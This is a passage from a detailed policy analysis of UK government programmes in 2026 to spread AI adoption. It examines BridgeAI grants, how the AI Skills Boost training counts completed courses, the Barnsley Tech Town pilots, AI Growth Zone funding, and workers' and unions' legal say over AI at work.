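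There is also a legal complication. In both of its 2025 competitions, Innovate UK ruled out projects that depend on using domestic inputs, giving the example of a baker whose grant requires 50% UK flour. A grant that a manufacturer can have only if it uses British AI looks rather similar. Innovate UK can probably avoid the problem by treating the AI company as a partner in a research project and setting rules about where partners are registered and do their work, as it has long done. For example, applicants for the training tools money could use an overseas subcontractor only if they showed why UK ones could not do the job, and a lower price was not enough.

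The condition is therefore easier to defend as help for AI suppliers than as help for adoption. It should do little harm where firms need something specialised that nobody yet sells, such as a system for inspecting one type of factory part. It makes less sense for general office work, where good products are already on sale. A simple test of the matches would be whether each business is still paying for the tool a year after its grant ends.

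### Progress by December 2026

Six months after the summit, Innovate UK does not appear to have opened a competition or made an award under the new fund. In September 2026 the programme's web page, *BridgeAI*, still listed the original four sectors and did not mention the second £100 million. That month's *Future research and innovation funding opportunities*, from UKRI, included a £5 million competition on AI adoption, but it was for research in science and engineering. UKRI warns that it does not list every competition in advance, so a BridgeAI one could still open at short notice.

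Results would take much longer. UKRI expects to keep its standard competitions open for at least eight weeks. In the competition for training tools, Innovate UK invited applications in November 2024 and told applicants the outcome in March 2025. It wanted projects to start by June and last six to ten months. If it opened the new fund in December 2026 and kept the same pace, businesses would begin their trials around July 2027 and finish them in the first half of 2028.

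## Free AI training with Cisco, IBM and other companies

AI Skills Boost is meant to reach 10 million workers, while BridgeAI's grants may reach a few hundred firms. The training costs the government far less than the grants because technology companies make the courses and give them away. Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that partners deliver it "at no cost to government" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Probably little of the £200 million is therefore spent on courses, although some of it could go on promoting them.

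### What a learner gets

The courses are listed on the AI Skills Hub website. PwC UK, the British arm of the accounting and consulting firm, designed the site with Innovate UK and is the programme's delivery partner (PwC UK, 2026). Learners create an account, choose a course from the catalogue and often follow a link to the provider's own site. In January 2026 the catalogue had more than 590 courses, from 20-minute modules to full master's degrees (Patel, 2026, *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, FE Week).

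The free training that ministers advertise is a small part of that catalogue. It consisted of 14 foundation courses at the January launch, according to techUK (2026). The Hub's page listed them as taking from 20 minutes to a day, according to *AI Skills Hub*, a critique by the agency Content Design London.

A guide by the current account provider thinkmoney lists some of the free courses. Google offers an introduction to generative AI, which produces text and images. IBM has a beginners' course on AI, and Microsoft and the training company Founderz have one on using AI in business. According to the guide, such courses cover how AI developed, how to write prompts (the instructions a user gives an AI tool) and how to use the tools in real work. Patel lists others that the Hub offered to beginners. One teaches Gemini, Google's AI assistant, inside Google's office software. Another, from the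 Alan Turing Institute, covers the mathematics of machine learning, which would be of little help with everyday tasks such as writing emails.

Skills England, the government's skills agency, sets the standard for approving courses. Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) lists six skills:

- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using AI for routine tasks, such as drafting messages
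- using simple software to automate tasks, such as sending reminders
- adjusting a tool's settings, for example to change its tone or protect privacy
- understanding the risks of AI, including when to rely on one's own judgement
- analysing information with AI and checking the results for errors

Anyone who finishes an AI Skills Boost course covering all six foundation skills gets a virtual badge to put on a CV or social media profile. The benchmark lists what a course should cover but sets no minimum length and requires no test, so an employer can conclude only that the holder finished a course on the right subjects. A 20-minute course would have a little over three minutes for each skill. The agency's chair, Smith (2026), wrote in *AI Skills Boost* that the badge confirms the holder has learned all the foundation skills, but the benchmark does not support such a strong claim.

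### How the target grew

SAS, a software company and one of the eleven founding partners, said Starmer's original target of 7.5 million workers was 20% of the workforce. The companies agreed to provide free training materials for five years, according to the UK Government's *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*.

When Kendall raised the target to 10 million workers in January 2026, she added that at least 2 million of them should be employees of SMEs. The Federation of Small Businesses said at the time that 46% of small businesses lacked the skills or knowledge to use AI well. But the UK government attributed the higher target mainly to new partners, above all the NHS, Britain's biggest employer. Much of the extra 2.5 million could therefore be public sector staff, whose training would not directly increase AI adoption by businesses.

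Ministers do not appear to have defined what a worker must do to count towards the target. So far they have reported progress as the number of courses completed.

### Why completed courses are not trained workers

By January 2026 partners had reported 1,001,147 completed courses, and by the June summit the total was over 1.7 million. The government does not appear to have published a newer count by early December, although on 1 December it still described the programme as part of its drive for AI adoption.

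According to the UK Government's explainer *AI Skills Boost* (2026), the January figure covers all AI courses that the eleven founding partners had delivered since June 2025, from basic introductions to advanced training for machine learning engineers. It includes courses that the partners gave their own employees and courses taken through One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive. An engineer at Microsoft who took three advanced courses could therefore add three to the total, although Microsoft would probably have trained that engineer anyway.

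The companies calculated the numbers themselves. DSIT said the data was commercially sensitive and did not publish a breakdown by company or course, so outsiders cannot tell how many people took more than one course. A person who took one course with Google and another with IBM would presumably count twice.

Registrations on the Hub are the nearest thing to a published count of people, and they are far lower:

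| Date | Courses completed, all partners | Learners registered on the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | 1,001,147 | Just over 2,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | No figure | 55,952 |
| 24 April 2026 | No figure | 65,965 |
| 8 June 2026 | Over 1.7 million | No figure |

Nearly all of the first million courses must have taken place outside the Hub, and they came before Skills England published its benchmark. Many would probably have happened without the programme, since several partners were already training people on a large scale. Google says it has trained 1.2 million people in Britain since 2015, and Microsoft says it has trained more than 1.5 million in AI.

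The January publicity brought people to the Hub, with about 1,100 new learners a day until mid-March and about 280 a day over the next five weeks. Even if every learner registered by late April had completed two courses, they would account for less than a fifth of the 700,000 courses that partners added between January and June.

An MP asked DSIT how many people had taken courses through the Hub. On 5 June, the department gave the number of registered learners and repeated the figure of over 1 million courses, but did not say how many people had finished one (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

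In 2020 the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on an earlier scheme, the "skills toolkit", a website that directed people to free digital and numeracy courses. Patel recalls that officials counted web hits as registrations and counted some courses as complete after a user spent three minutes on a page. The statistics regulator raised concerns, and the department stopped publishing the data for a time. There is no evidence that AI Skills Boost partners count this way, but the government has not published the rules they follow.

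### The pace needed to reach 10 million

Partners reported about 130,000 completed courses a month from June 2025 to January 2026, and about 160,000 a month from January to June 2026. The pace they need to meet the target depends on how many courses each person takes and on whether "by 2030" means the end of 2029 or the end of 2030. The table starts from the 1.7 million courses completed by June 2026.

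| Courses per person | People trained by June 2026 | Courses needed in all | Monthly pace to finish by end of 2029 | Monthly pace to finish by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 million | 10 million | 194,000 | 152,000 |
| 2 | 850,000 | 20 million | 428,000 | 334,000 |
| 3 | 570,000 | 30 million | 662,000 | 517,000 |

If a different person took each course, partners would just reach the target in late 2030 at their recent pace. If people took two courses each on average, partners would have trained about 5.2 million people by the end of 2030 at that pace, and would have to double it to reach the target. The government has not published the average, but it is very unlikely to be exactly one, because the total includes the training that technology companies give their own staff.

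The count could also rise much faster if a short module became compulsory for all NHS staff, who number well over a million. That would add a million different people within months and bring ministers much closer to their target, but it wouldn't show whether the training was useful.

The target for SMEs is harder to follow, because the government has published no count of SME employees at all.

### What the companies promised

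The table shows what five of the promises in the UK government's June announcement involve, along with Adobe's promise. Adobe joined AI Skills Boost during London Tech Week that month.

| Company | What it announced | What kind of promise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | A memorandum of understanding with DSIT to explore more support for AI Skills Boost, Barnsley's Tech Town and TechFirst | An intention |
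| IBM | New free AI courses on SkillsBuild, its existing training platform | A commitment, with no number of courses or learners |
| Deloitte and Nvidia | Adopt 100, which matches Deloitte's clients with selected AI products | A new business programme |
| eBay | More training for businesses that sell on its site, and a pilot of local training in Barnsley | A commitment that extends existing work |
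| Multiverse | A technology hub in Edinburgh and 200 new jobs across the UK | An expansion of its own business |
| Adobe | Free access to its Digital Academy courses through the Hub | A commitment to share existing courses |

Cisco promised the least. A memorandum of understanding normally creates no legal obligation, and this one commits the company only to "explore ways" of helping. Computer Weekly's *UK government and Cisco unveil AI, digital skills initiative* (2026) describes a collaboration to increase AI adoption and widen access to digital skills, aims that nobody could hold Cisco to. Cisco's Networking Academy had already trained close to 600,000 people in the UK since 1998 without the memorandum.

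IBM's promise is firmer because anyone can check whether new courses have appeared. Adobe's courses were already available on YouTube, LinkedIn Learning, Coursera and IBM's SkillsBuild, so the main benefit of adding them to the Hub is that more people may find them.

Adopt 100 could directly increase AI use because it connects businesses with suppliers. But it is for Deloitte's clients, who already pay for advice, and has little to do with free training for workers. Multiverse sells AI training to employers, and its new jobs suggest that it expects to sell more.

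eBay has since added to its promise. On 1 December it extended AI Activate, its programme for small sellers, through 2027, with practical training and another six months of free access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot. This was part of a wider offer from 17 technology and finance firms, which the government calls the SME Technology Adoption Accelerator. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) gives numbers that most of the June promises lack. Google is offering 5,000 free licences for its career certificates, and Intuit is opening a training module first to 15,000 small businesses. Visa's foundation is supporting free help for more than 157,000 small firms in the UK and Ireland over three years.

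The December offer is aimed particularly at shops and hospitality businesses, which the June package largely missed. Much of it is temporary discounts, such as 95% off Xero's accounting software for six months. Discounts attracted few firms to Help to Grow: Digital, but this time the suppliers are paying for them, so low take-up would waste less public money. Some suppliers are also adding workshops or coaching that might help a business decide what it needs.

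### Complaints about the courses and the website

Ministers advertised free training for all, but about 60% of the courses on the Hub, which would be roughly 350, charged a fee when Patel checked. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told the newspaper that users would be asked to pay within a few clicks. She feared the Hub could become a marketing tool for expensive courses. In the government's defence, the promise of free training applied to the foundation courses, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon charged for only four of their 137 courses. But beginners may not know which courses the promise covers.

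Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* that the Hub also reportedly listed fake courses, courses that no longer existed and courses with mistakes about British law. Lovelace, in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*, describes one course that explained "fair use", an American copyright doctrine that does not exist in the UK. The course disappeared from the Hub soon after Lovelace asked DSIT about it. VinciWorks, which made it, said it had no connection with the Hub and that nobody had consulted it.

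Phil Smith responded to complaints about quality by saying that Skills England had worked rapidly with technology companies to make sure the chosen courses were good enough for employers. His reply answers complaints about the 14 foundation courses but doesn't explain how hundreds of others got into the catalogue, apparently without anyone checking whether they suited British learners.

Content Design London's reviewers found that the website failed to meet basic accessibility needs, had confusing navigation and did not make clear whom it was for. During registration, users had to answer questions about BridgeAI's four original sectors, which suggests that the Hub started as part of that programme and that nobody fully adapted it when ministers opened it to everyone. The agency argued that a single page of links to the 14 courses would have served the same purpose for a tiny fraction of the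 cost.

The contract was worth £4,148,645 before VAT, according to a notice from UK Research and Innovation. That is about £63 for each learner registered by late April. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords that the money also paid for research, outreach to employers and help for businesses adopting AI. PwC says it had held more than 65 events by January. It is therefore unfair to compare the contract with a page of links. However, Lloyd did not say how much was spent on each activity, and paying for outreach does not excuse an inaccessible website.

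The most serious objection is that the companies are training their future customers. Carmi and colleagues say the 14 foundation courses all came from large American organisations (although Accenture, which made some of them, has its headquarters in Ireland) and taught people on those organisations' own platforms. They want courses that also cover people's rights, how to negotiate over AI at work and whether to use it at all.

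The benchmark partly answers this objection. Its six skills apply to any AI tool, and one of them includes deciding when not to rely on AI. But it does not cover rights or negotiation. Skills England is also not entirely independent of the industry. It wrote the benchmark with industry experts, and Smith also co-chairs the Digital Skills Council, an advisory body whose members include senior figures from Multiverse and techUK, both partners in the programme.

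Someone who can write a clear prompt for Gemini can write one for a rival tool, so learning on one company's product has some value. But free courses give the biggest suppliers an advantage that smaller ones cannot easily match, which is in tension with BridgeAI's support for British suppliers.

### Whether short courses change how people work

The government estimates that training 10 million workers would add over £7.5 billion a year to the economy. Officials took the average output of a worker, about £77,000 a year, and assumed that training would raise it by 1%. For someone who works 37 hours a week, that is roughly equivalent to saving 22 minutes a week and using them well. The assumption is fairly modest, but the government calls the result highly uncertain.

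Officials also cite International Monetary Fund research linking AI skills in the UK with wages about 7.5% to 8% higher within the same occupation. This is a correlation, and people with AI skills may earn more for other reasons, such as working for more successful firms. The research also provides little evidence about the value of a 20-minute introduction.

Skills England's main study of AI training, *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026), came out two days after the summit. It drew on 23 workshops with around 150 organisations, ten case studies and 536 responses to an employer survey. Ameen, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that employers were interested in training but short of time. Many courses were too general, hard to judge or unconnected to people's jobs, and staff often taught themselves by trial and error.

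Ameen draws six principles from this evidence: training should be practical, easy to reach, built into everyday work, short and flexible, able to grow across an organisation, and up to date. AI Skills Boost does well on access and length but badly on practicality and fitting into everyday work, because a course for every adult cannot cover the particular tasks of a care worker or an accountant. Ameen concludes that AI training should not be a one-off course or a simple demonstration of a tool, but the shortest foundation courses can fairly be described that way.

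The study shows what employers and trainers believe works. Ameen did not compare the output of people who had taken a course with that of similar people who had not, so the study cannot show whether training made anyone more productive. The participants were also not typical. More than 44% of the organisations surveyed used AI tools every day, whereas only about one firm in six in DSIT's 2025 survey used AI at all. Growth in AI use since then may explain some of the difference, but employers who already use AI were probably more likely to respond. The workshop organisers deliberately chose people with relevant expertise, according to Skills England's *Research evidence, analysis and methodology*, which makes the workshops useful for collecting ideas about course design but poorly suited to measuring effects.

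Skills England has accepted the main conclusion. A week later, Slater (2026) wrote in *AI skills at work*, on the agency's blog, that effective training is "not just about sending staff on a course". Staff also need time to try things out and examples from their own work. Skills England's *Employer guide* turns the six principles into a checklist that could help in approving courses. Adding it to the January benchmark would be a simple improvement, since the benchmark covers course content but not teaching methods. Barnsley will be a place to see whether job-specific training does better. Four projects there are sharing more than £800,000 to bring AI skills into workplaces, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026).

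Longer training reaches far fewer people. Only about 500 people started England's new AI and automation apprenticeship between its approval in December 2025 and April 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026). 86% of them had already worked for their employer for more than a year, so firms were mostly using it to retrain existing staff. An apprenticeship takes far more staff time than a short course, which helps to explain the difference in numbers.

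Singapore has subsidised adult training for years but has not solved the problem of measuring its effects. Its Ministry of Education (2026) reported that 44% of the 8,000 people who had completed its IT career transition programmes found new jobs within six months. The ministry does not generally track job placements after shorter courses, because those are meant to help people do their current jobs better. The effect of a short course therefore has to be measured at work, where it is harder to see.

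Lloyd told the Lords that the British government would judge value for money partly by surveys of learners' skills and by productivity gains such as time saved. Surveys of learners would not be enough, because people who choose to take a course are likely to be keener on AI than their colleagues. The NHS could run a better test by offering the training to randomly chosen hospitals several months before others. Researchers could then compare how much staff in the two groups used AI and how long they spent on the same administrative tasks.

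## Local support in Barnsley and the AI Growth Zones

AI Skills Boost offers everyone the same online courses, while the package's two local schemes pay for help in particular places, much of it in person. These schemes are the Tech Town programme, which so far covers only Barnsley, and the £5 million for each AI Growth Zone.

### What a Tech Town is

Barnsley, a former coal-mining town whose borough has about 250,000 people, became the first Tech Town on 3 February 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Tech Town*, a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, described a partnership between DSIT and Barnsley Council with four aims:

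- teaching people about AI in schools, colleges and community spaces
- bringing new technology into Barnsley Hospital
- expanding the Seam Digital Campus, a site for digital businesses in the town
- testing ideas that could improve public services and help the local economy

The work is due to last 18 months, until about August 2027. Microsoft, Cisco, Adobe and Google backed it at the launch, according to the UK government's *Barnsley becomes UK's first government-backed Tech Town*. *National blueprint*, from the regional business site Prolific North, found few details in the announcement and no figures for jobs.

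In an article that DSIT (2026) published, Kendall justified choosing Barnsley partly by its history, writing that the town had been at the heart of the industrial revolution and could now be a showcase for the next one. There were also practical reasons. The council already wanted Barnsley to be the country's leading digital town, and it was among the first councils to give large numbers of staff Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The town had 33 digital businesses on the Seam campus and a £15 million technology training centre nearby. Kendall said Barnsley had invited her, and ministers do not seem to have held a competition.

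Since the break-up of DSIT, the Cabinet Office has made most of the announcements about Barnsley, usually with another department. Narayan is still the minister in charge.

The June package included money for more Tech Towns, but the government does not appear to have named a second one by early December or explained how a town could apply. Ministers promised the expansion before they could have known whether the council's first AI course for small businesses or the main training fund worked. In June, the course was only just starting and the fund had not yet opened.

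### The four training projects

That fund, the AI Upskilling Challenge Fund, is worth £800,000. In March, the UK government's *Faster care for patients, less admin for NHS staff* said the fund would open in May and winners would be known by the summer. The fund opened in mid-July, according to Barnsley Council's *Barnsley Tech Town's £800,000 AI skills fund opens for applications* (2026), and the Cabinet Office named the four winners on 3 November.

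The UK government's *Barnsley AI Upskilling Fund* allowed each winner to ask for between £100,000 and £350,000. Officials have not published the individual awards, so the last column of the table gives the lowest and highest cost those limits allow.

| Who runs it | Who takes part | What they learn | Possible cost to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnsley College | Hospital and social care staff, and other residents (no number given) | The basics, in taster sessions at mobile training units | Unknown |
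| Atheni | 140 people, most aged 40 or over, in six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms | How to use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork | About £700 to £2,500 a person |
| Fossu, with Barnsley YMCA, Postnatal Minds and the local chamber of commerce | 100 residents, including young people and women returning to work | How to use AI to solve problems facing local businesses and community groups | £1,000 to £3,500 a person |
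| Optimise Cyber Solutions, with Abbeydale Training | 20 small businesses | How to move from knowing about AI to using it safely at work | £5,000 to £17,500 a business |

Atheni's project is the least like a general online course. Its trainers will build the AI tools around each company's own documents, so an estimator at a building firm might learn to draft a tender from the firm's earlier ones. This is close to Ameen's recommendation for Skills England that training be practical and fit into everyday work. The college's taster sessions are more like the short courses in AI Skills Boost, but the college takes them to people who might never look for a course online.

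Fossu already runs a ten-week evening course for small business owners in Barnsley, under the name Ignite AI. DSIT funded the course as part of Tech Town. The new fund cannot pay for anything already available to the public, so Fossu's new project has to be different from the course. It will include "buildathons", events where people make something with AI in a short time.

The projects will reach fewer businesses than the government suggested. In March, it said the fund aimed to support "hundreds of businesses" as well as the local community. Atheni and Optimise will work with 26 between them, although the college and Fossu may also help some employers. Barnsley Council's *Barnsley launches phase one of the National Centre for Digital Technologies* (2026) describes two other Tech Town courses: Ignite AI, for two groups of 15 small businesses, and MeldAI, a six-month programme for the leadership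 teams of five larger ones. Together, these projects and courses will give substantial help to about 60 of the borough's several thousand businesses.

### How the government will judge the projects

The UK government listed the evidence that projects should collect but set no threshold for the fund's success, such as a number of firms that must still be using AI a year later. Projects working with priority industries should look for better AI skills and early signs of higher productivity. Those working with groups that existing training doesn't reach should find out whether people keep attending, grow in confidence and get better or more secure work. An evaluator appointed by DSIT will interview participants and collect data from the projects, which must finish by 30 September 2027.

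Officials wrote that they were asking these questions because of a "current lack of clear evidence linking training to deployment". They also wanted to find out whether a lack of skills was the main thing stopping firms from using AI. Ministers had largely assumed it was when they set a target to train 10 million workers.

The published rules, however, do not mention a comparison group. Under these rules, trainers also give priority to firms with reasonable digital systems and committed leaders. These firms are more likely to succeed, but they might have started using AI without help, which makes their success harder to interpret. The government's case for the fund has the same weakness. The government cites an ONS figure that firms adopting advanced digital technologies have about 19% higher productivity per worker, but well-run firms may be both more productive and quicker to adopt new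 technology.

### Job placements, jobseekers and the hospital

The three other main pilots cover employment and health care. The AI Career Launchpad, worth more than £400,000, will give people of any age six months of training at Barnsley College and paid placements with employers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026). The government will fund the placements and later give the curriculum to other colleges. Firms that take trainees can have them try out AI on paperwork or customer service at little cost, so the scheme could increase AI adoption as well as employment.

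Getting Job Ready with AI was due to begin in September. Jobcentres refer people to it for help using AI to search for vacancies, write applications and practise for interviews. It is for people already comfortable with everyday technology, so it is unlikely to reach those who struggle most with applying for jobs online.

Cisco set out to create a "Living Lab" at Barnsley Hospital, where staff test AI tools that are ready to use. The aims are to reduce missed appointments, shorten waiting lists and cut paperwork. The hospital does not appear to have published results yet, but this pilot should be the easiest to measure because hospitals already record missed appointments and waiting times.

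### What the £5 million is for

Councils, regional authorities and companies can apply at any time to have a data centre site designated as an AI Growth Zone, according to the UK government's *AI Growth Zones (open for applications)*. When the government first invited interest in early 2025, it wanted sites with at least 500 megawatts of power, enough for about two million homes, or a clear plan for getting it. Approved zones get help with planning permission and electricity connections.

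The government may add to the five zones, since it has told MPs that it will keep reviewing applications. Lepone (2026) reported in *North Lincolnshire reveals progress in AI growth* that North Lincolnshire Council was still arguing for a zone in August. If ministers keep to the same terms, each new zone will cost another £5 million.

The UK government set the money aside for business adoption and skills in each area, but it does not seem to have said how a zone should divide it between firms and workers, or how many of each it should reach. Businesses near a data centre also have no obvious need for more help with AI than others, since a shop in Anglesey can use the same chatbot as a shop in London. The £5 million makes more sense as a way of giving the host area a share of the benefits.

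The area's share is small. The UK government estimated in a November 2025 policy paper that its reforms could save a single 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity, 16 times the area's one-off funding for adoption and skills. The area may gain more through tax. According to the law firm CMS, councils can keep all the growth in business rates (the tax on commercial property) from the zones for 25 years. But business rates are devolved in Wales and Scotland, where three of the five zones are, so this may apply only in England.

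£5 million could pay for about 25 projects the size of those in Barnsley. Its effect will depend on how widely each zone spreads it. The North East has about 2 million people, so spreading it evenly would provide £2.50 per person. Barnsley's training fund and job placement scheme together come to nearly £5 per resident.

No zone appears to have published an account of what it has done with the money. The North East has the clearest plans for skills. *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, by Dods Political Intelligence, describes a regional target agreed between the mayor and the government, programmes for students and teachers, and work placements. In Lanarkshire, a community fund will pay for training, coding clubs and local charities over 15 years, the government told the UK Parliament. The fund is separate from the £5 million, and most of it has little to do with businesses using AI.

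### How many lasting jobs data centres bring

Ministers expect the five zones to support up to 15,000 jobs and attract at least £28 billion of private investment. That is almost £1.9 million for each job, which is unusually high because so much of the money goes on buildings, chips and power equipment. The forecasts include 3,450 jobs in North Wales, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament, and more than 3,400 in Lanarkshire, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026).

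The main doubt is how many of these jobs will last. A data centre takes far more people to build than to run, and a job that a project "supports" may be temporary or with a supplier elsewhere. Dods Political Intelligence points out that the published figures are mostly commitments and forecasts. It also cites an analysis of planning data from August 2026, which found patchy activity across the zones, although the programme was still at an early stage.

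Supporters can reply that building large sites takes years and that data centres may attract other companies. The computer maker Dell is setting up its Scottish base in Lanarkshire, which offers some early support for the second point. The zones could also benefit areas that lost their old industries and have few other offers of investment on this scale.

The sceptics have the stronger case on permanent jobs at the data centres, but neither side has good evidence about the wider effect. To settle the question, the government would need to publish how many permanent jobs each site has some years after opening, how many went to local people, and how many suppliers moved in or expanded. If the number of permanent jobs is small, the £5 million will matter more, because better skills and more productive firms would be among the few lasting benefits for most residents.

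### Money for mayors

According to Ingham, the local AI partnerships in Healey's October package will be with mayoral strategic authorities, the bodies that English mayors lead across several council areas. The partnerships get £30 million, more than all five Growth Zones combined, but England has more than a dozen of these authorities, so an equal split would give each less than £2.5 million. The Treasury does not seem to have said how it will divide the money or when the partnerships will start. The Welsh and Scottish zones cannot benefit, but Barnsley might get more funding through the mayor of South Yorkshire.

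Mayors are in some ways a better choice than single towns. They already run adult skills budgets and business support across whole regions, so they could add AI advice to services that firms know. The new government may have decided to work through mayors instead of naming more Tech Towns, which would explain why there is no second one, but ministers have not said so.

The first agreement with a mayor since the October package is a 12-month partnership that Narayan and the Liverpool City Region's mayor, Steve Rotheram, agreed on 20 November. Government AI engineers will work inside the region's councils from January 2027. They will build tools to help 16 to 24-year-olds into work or training, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). The partnership is for using AI in public services, and nothing in the announcement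 suggests that the £30 million is paying for it.

### What a pilot in one town can show

Ministers call Barnsley a "national blueprint". Before other towns copy it, they need to know how much AI use would have grown there without the training. AI use is rising across the country, so more Barnsley firms will use it in 2027 than in 2026 whether or not the training works.

DSIT had tried to answer this question before. In 2024, its Flexible AI Upskilling Fund offered to pay half the cost of AI training for small firms in professional and business services. Officials expected to choose the winners by lottery, according to the UK government's *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot*. This would have allowed a fair test, because the winners and losers would have differed only by luck. DSIT had hoped to help 2,000 firms, but only 553 applied, too few for the planned test, so it dropped the plan.

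DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), conducted by the consultancy Ipsos, found that only 181 firms claimed any money and that the fund paid out £381,096 of its £7.4 million. Many of these firms were already committed to training their staff in AI, and most of the employees who answered a survey had received other AI training in the past year. Some firms also struggled to find a suitable course. The Barnsley projects avoid this problem by sending trainers to the firms, but like the fund, they could easily attract businesses that were already keen.

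Barnsley is also too small for a convincing trial of its own. Suppose researchers compared the 26 firms in the Atheni and Optimise projects with 26 similar untrained firms, and 30% of the untrained firms were using AI in an important task a year later. About 68% of the trained firms would have to be doing so for the study to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference. With 200 firms in each group, 44% would be enough.

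Comparing Barnsley with similar towns would not solve the problem. If the 60 or so businesses getting substantial help produced 2% of the borough's output and all became 10% more productive, total output would rise by 0.2%, a change small enough for one factory opening or closing to hide. Barnsley was also unusually keen and well prepared, so a clear success there might not be repeated in a town without a digital campus or an enthusiastic council.

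The evaluator can still learn from the four projects. At Atheni's six firms, for example, half the staff could start the training three months after the others. Researchers could time both groups on the same task, such as preparing a quote, and have someone check the quotes for mistakes without knowing which group wrote them. A year later, they could check who was still using the tools. This would show whether the training helps people in firms like these, but not whether a whole town benefits.

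If the government goes ahead with the expansion, it could run a better test. Ministers could invite applications, shortlist ten suitable towns and choose five at random. The other five would be a fair comparison group and could have the programme later. Five towns per group would still be too few to detect a small change in the local economy, but researchers could follow several hundred firms that had asked for help before the draw. The main measures should be how many of those firms still use AI for a named task a year later, whether their output per worker has risen, and how much public money each additional lasting user has cost.

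## Trade unions, workers' say and first jobs

Unions have a larger role in the June package than in AI Skills Boost, whose founding partners were all companies. But Kendall's call for employers to give workers a say over AI was not binding.

### What ministers promised

At the summit, Kendall said workers should have change "done with them and not to them". She urged employers to talk to their staff and unions about using AI to improve jobs, partly because workers often know best where a new tool would help. But she announced no new rights for workers and no penalty for employers who ignored her, and the package did not require firms to tell staff before introducing AI.

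The unions also gained a place in policymaking. Prospect leader Mike Clancy co-chairs the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, and the UK government promised unions a part in the Jobs Plans, which deal with workforce problems in each Industrial Strategy sector. David Hallett, one of the AI Champions, suggested union-approved AI training for life sciences staff, but ministers have not adopted the champions' plans as policy. These roles give unions influence over advice and pilots, but they do not give anyone a say in what happens at a particular workplace.

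### What the law already requires

British law places no general duty on employers to consult staff before introducing AI, but several older duties can apply, depending on what the technology does and how many people it affects.

| Law | When it applies | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 | The employer proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days | Consult unions or elected representatives on avoiding or reducing the dismissals, starting at least 30 days before the first one (45 days for 100 or more) |
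| Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 | The firm has at least 50 employees, and enough of them (normally 2%, and at least 15 people) ask for an arrangement | Under the default rules, consult on decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised |
| Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 | A union that the employer recognises has appointed safety representatives | Consult them on what new technology means for health and safety |
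| UK General Data Protection Regulation | The use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, as some monitoring of staff does | Assess the risk and, where appropriate, ask the people affected for their views |

The 2004 regulations come closest to what Kendall described, but few workforces have used them, and an employer that has consulted properly can go ahead even if its staff object. Unions that win recognition through the statutory procedure can insist on negotiating over pay, hours and holidays, but not over technology. Only about one in eight private sector employees belongs to a union, so many firms have no union to talk to. German workers have a stronger position because, where they have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff.

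Redundancy law also does nothing for people a firm never hires. A company that stops recruiting graduates because software now does their work has no redundancies to consult on. Ministers are relying on a voluntary scheme, the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, to address this problem, even though this is where workers have the least legal protection.

### What unions want and how employers answer

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most large British unions belong, wants the law to make employers consult unions before using AI for high-risk decisions, such as whom to hire or dismiss. Its draft bill, published in April 2024, would also let workers ask for a human to review such a decision. Before the 2024 election, Labour made a narrower promise that employers would have to consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology. Kendall did not mention that promise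 in her summit speech.

Some unions can get commitments on AI without a new law. In a December 2025 vote, members of Equity, the performers' union, overwhelmingly said they would refuse digital scanning on set, which put pressure on producers to agree protections. Actors can apply this pressure because a production needs them in person. A call centre worker whose employer is testing a chatbot has much less bargaining power.

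Prospect, Clancy's union, represents engineers, scientists and other specialists. In the UK government's *Entry-level jobs support, AI bootcamps and tech training*, Clancy said there was a "short window of opportunity" to make AI support jobs instead of destroying them. He pointed out that young workers hold some of the most exposed jobs, and he warned employers against cutting off their routes to a career in pursuit of efficiency. Co-chairing the Alliance gives him a chance to influence employers early. The risk for Prospect is that companies join the voluntary scheme, which the union has publicly backed, and then cut their junior jobs anyway.

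Employers' organisations tend to say that AI is changing junior work more than removing it. The CBI, which represents large and medium-sized businesses, says in its *AI Skills Report* that routine early-career tasks are changing and new responsibilities for overseeing AI are emerging. techUK (2026) says that its members are committed to keeping routes into work open, and that claims that AI is already displacing large numbers of young workers are contested.

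AI is now part of ordinary office software, so a legal duty to consult staff before every update would slow its adoption, which ministers want to speed up. A duty limited to systems that affect hiring, pay, monitoring or dismissal would avoid most of this delay. Mistakes in these systems can do serious harm, and workers often cannot see how the system reached its decision. For these uses the unions have the better argument, because the employers who respond to an appeal to goodwill are mostly those who would have consulted their staff anyway.

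### Whether involving workers speeds up adoption

Ministers say consultation helps business too. In its interim response to the AI Champions, the government said adoption happens "faster, deeper and more effectively" when workers are involved. It cited only the Pissarides Review, a study of technology and work by the Institute for the Future of Work under the Nobel Prize-winning economist Christopher Pissarides.

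The Review's researchers surveyed about 1,000 British firms on their use of AI and robotics. Managers who invested in their staff and involved them in decisions tended to report better effects on jobs and skills. This is weak evidence that consultation causes faster adoption, since well-run firms are likely both to consult staff and to adopt faster, and the managers were judging their own companies.

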